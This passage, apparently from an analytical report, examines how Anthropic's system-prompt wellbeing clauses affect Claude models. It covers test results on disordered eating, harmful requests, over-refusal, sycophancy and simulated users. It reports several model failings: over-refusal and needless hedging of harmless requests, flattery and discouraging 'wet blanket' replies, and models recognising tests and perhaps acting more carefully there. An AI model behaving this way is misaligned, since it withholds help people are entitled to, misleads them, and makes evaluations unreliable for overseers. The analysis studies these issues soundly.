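The experts' remarks also help to explain why the prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 lack the over-reliance paragraph that the prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had. Anthropic found Opus 5 less likely than Opus 4.8 to tell people at risk that it would always be available. It made a similar comparison between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 in conversations about disordered eating. These comparisons support the idea that training had made the paragraph less necessary, though the experts didn't discuss the other habits it forbids.

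### Disordered eating

Without a prompt, Fable 5 gave harmless replies to 97.88 per cent of single messages that suggested a risk of disordered eating, and to 99.67 per cent with the prompt. Unsuitable replies fell from about one in 47 to one in 300. Fable 5.1 scored lower without its prompt, at 95.69 per cent, but reached 99.43 per cent with it. Anthropic had added nothing specific to disordered eating for that release, so the older clauses, together with the rest of the prompt, made up for most of the difference between the two models.

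Anthropic has no multi-turn score for this subject and relies on its experts' reading of the transcripts. The experts found that after a user described eating too little, the model behind Fable 5 often brought up calorie counts or body mass index, mostly to persuade the user that the eating was disordered. Opus 5 did the same, and Anthropic noted that this contradicts the advice of eating-disorder experts. The finding explains why the rule on numbers also covers figures that Claude gives as a warning, which a model is especially likely to produce when it is trying to help.

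The prompt largely corrected this in Fable 5, along with the model's tendency to invent motives for a user's eating. Fable 5.1 was better with users who described bingeing or purging, but it still calculated figures for those who were restricting their eating, though less often with the prompt.

Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its system prompt refused only 0.02 per cent of harmless questions about food, fitness and health. But the test used single messages, so it can't detect any drawbacks the rule on numbers has for users later in a chat.

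The tests also support the correction about the closed NEDA helpline. In June, Anthropic warned developers that the model might still recommend the helpline when used without the app's prompt.

### Harmful requests and over-refusal

The next table covers all 16 policy areas, most of which are unrelated to wellbeing. In each cell, the first figure comes from tests without a system prompt and the second from tests with the app's prompt. The figures for the two oldest models again come from the Fable 5 tests.

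| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71%, 98.29% | 0.40%, 0.91% |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46%, 98.79% | 0.35%, 0.49% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94%, 98.51% | 0.01%, 0.49% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65%, 99.20% | 0.59%, 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34%, 98.54% | 0.09%, 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67%, 99.53% | 0%, 0.34% |

Fable 5.1 has the worst score in the table without a system prompt and the best with one. Much of its poor performance involved illegal drugs. In one test it declined to give the dose a user asked for but explained other practical details. Anthropic grades these replies strictly, and many of those it counted as failures had discouraged drug use. The prompt therefore affects this score partly by changing how much detail Claude gives when it is trying to keep someone safe.

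Anthropic came closest to testing a single clause with the rule on illicit drugs that it wrote for Fable 5. After adding the rule, Anthropic saw a significant improvement in responses to single messages about drugs, but it gave no figures. It had also changed other parts of the prompt for the same release, though few of those changes would affect a question about drugs.

The prompt did not raise scores in the multi-turn election test. Opus 5 scored 91 per cent both with and without it, while Sonnet 5 fell from 91 to 87 with the prompt and Fable 5.1 from 90 to 88. Both falls are within the margins of error. If any long prompt made Claude more careful, the election scores should have risen too, so the large gains on suicide and self-harm probably depend on what the prompt says about them.

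Refusals of harmless requests rise slightly but noticeably with the prompt. Fable 5 refused about one harmless request in 10,000 without the prompt and one in 200 with it. Sonnet 5 refused the most, about one in 65. Anthropic traced most of its increase over Sonnet 4.6 to questions about explosives, so the wellbeing clauses don't explain that part of the increase. On harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and both Fable models refused 0.45 per cent with the prompt. Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate instead fell from 0.21 per cent without its prompt to 0.03 per cent with it.

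These figures count only refusals, but over-refusal can also include needless hedging. A correct answer followed by an unnecessary warning counts as a success. Several wellbeing clauses are more likely to cause needless hedging than an outright refusal, and the scores would hardly reflect it.

### Sycophancy and "wet blanket" replies

Anthropic measures sycophancy mainly with what it calls an automated behavioural audit. One AI model, the investigator, makes up a situation and talks to the model under test. Another, the judge, scores the transcript on several dozen traits. Anthropic ran about 2,900 of these investigations on each model in the Fable 5 round, based on roughly 1,450 descriptions of situations. The judge scores every transcript on every trait, so even a conversation about code gets a sycophancy score. This lowers the average, and Anthropic recommends using the scores only to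 compare models.

The audit can't show what a ban on opening praise did. The investigator can write its own system prompt for each situation, so the test doesn't regularly include the app's prompt, and Anthropic isn't comparing results with and without it. The score also combines excessive praise with "validation of bad ideas", so a clause that removed only opening compliments might hardly change the average.

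In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 in its audit, on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. The published Opus 4.1 prompt had the ban on opening praise and the clauses on critical evaluation and honest feedback, but the newer models' prompts had none of these. Anthropic may well have dropped the clauses because training had reduced the problem. The audit can't confirm this because it didn't compare the models as people used them in the app.

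There is some outside evidence on the models, though again not on the prompts. The non-profit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran Petri, a smaller public version of the audit, on Mythos 5. They used 173 situations and judge models from three companies, which reduces the risk of Claude models grading each other leniently. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was level with other recent Claude models on nearly all of the six traits, including sycophancy, and ahead of competing models.

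A model can also become less sycophantic by becoming unpleasant. In June 2026, Anthropic began reporting a trait it calls "wet blanket", which means being excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising towards the user. If someone asked about the house-plant business, a wet-blanket reply might lecture them that leaving a salaried job is irresponsible.

Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to dampen enthusiasm. In pre-release use, people inside Anthropic also found it less sycophantic and described its tone in personal conversations as cooler and more reserved, and outside users broadly agreed.

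Making a model less discouraging doesn't have to make it more sycophantic. Mythos 5 was clearly less discouraging than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reported no general rise in sycophancy. However, Mythos 5's scores can't be compared with Sonnet 5's because Anthropic changed the investigator between the two audits. Anthropic's summaries for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 rank the models on misaligned behaviour in general, which is too broad a measure to show much about flattery.

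Another test from late 2025 shows how much training can affect a model's readiness to push back. Anthropic gave its models old conversations in which an earlier Claude might have been sycophantic, and checked whether they changed course. Haiku 4.5 did so 37 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5 per cent and Opus 4.5 10 per cent. Anthropic said it had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had then reduced this in Opus 4.5. By the end of November 2025 all three models had the same push-back clause in their published prompts, so the clause can't explain the difference.

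Anthropic didn't select conversations in which the earlier replies were bad, so some presumably needed no correction, and the percentages may be less alarming than they look. The models seldom departed from replies they read as their own, which offers modest support for the idea that an opening compliment makes later criticism less likely. However, the test doesn't show whether the same happens between sentences within a single reply.

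### Simulated users and real ones

In the multi-turn tests, a Claude model writes the user's messages from a description, and the test ends with the last reply. Real users might close the app after one message, hide how bad things are or come back a month later. The scores therefore can't show whether a clause led anyone to ring a helpline, eat a proper meal or feel less alone.

The tests also score replies on the assumption that Anthropic is right about what makes a good reply. When Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than Sonnet 4.6 on single messages about self-harm, Anthropic explained that Sonnet 5 had suggested substitutes for self-harm more often. The prompt tells Claude not to suggest substitutes that involve discomfort or pain. Part of the improvement with the prompt therefore comes from Claude following a rule that is already built into the scoring. If one of these substitutes helps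 some people, Claude could score better while helping those people less.

Recent models can sometimes recognise that they are in a test. Sonnet 5 described its situation as a test much more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also found that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. If Claude is more careful when a conversation looks like a test, its scores with and without the system prompt will both be too high. The gap between them may be more reliable, unless the prompt changes how realistic the conversation seems.

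It is also unclear which prompts the results apply to, because Anthropic tested near-final texts, sometimes revised them after release, and uses unpublished versions in many chats. If those versions contain the same wellbeing section, the results should apply to them fairly well. The long-conversation reminder and the helpline banner could also make real conversations go better or worse than the simulated ones.

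### An experiment on one clause

To isolate the effect of one clause, a researcher would change only that clause and keep the model, the settings and the rest of the prompt the same. The sentence in the Fable 5.1 prompt about not telling people that self-harm works is a good candidate. The researcher would compare the prompt containing it with a version that replaces it with a neutral sentence of similar length.

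Simulated users react to what Claude writes, so the two conversations soon diverge and become hard to compare. The researcher could start with fixed transcripts that stop just before Claude's next reply, so that both versions answer the same text. Full conversations would then show whether a difference in one reply grows or fades. Clinicians could grade the replies without knowing which version produced them. They should check whether Claude endorses self-harm, and also whether it contradicts the user's own account or sounds cold, which are the likely side effects.

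The test would have to be much larger than Anthropic's seem to be. Suppose Claude endorses self-harm in 10 per cent of conversations without the sentence and 5 per cent with it. The researcher would need about 430 conversations for each version, instead of 50, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. Clauses also overlap, so removing one may change nothing because another has the same effect. It would therefore be worth adding the sentence to an otherwise empty prompt as well.

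Four versions of the Opus 5 prompt would be enough to test the effect on flattery. They would include both the old ban on opening praise and the push-back clause, only one of them, or neither. Under each version, Claude would assess several hundred business plans, half of them sound and half with a serious flaw, such as costs that equal the price. A simple program could count compliments in the first sentence. Human markers would check whether Claude found the flaw and whether it discouraged people whose plans were good. If the ban reduced compliments but didn't help Claude find more flaws, its effect would be largely cosmetic.

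Outside researchers could do most of this through the API with the published texts, although they would lack the tool instructions and reminders that Anthropic adds in the app. Anthropic could do it more easily because it already has a suicide and self-harm test and the July prompt for Opus 5. It could rerun the test with that prompt, adding only the two restored paragraphs.
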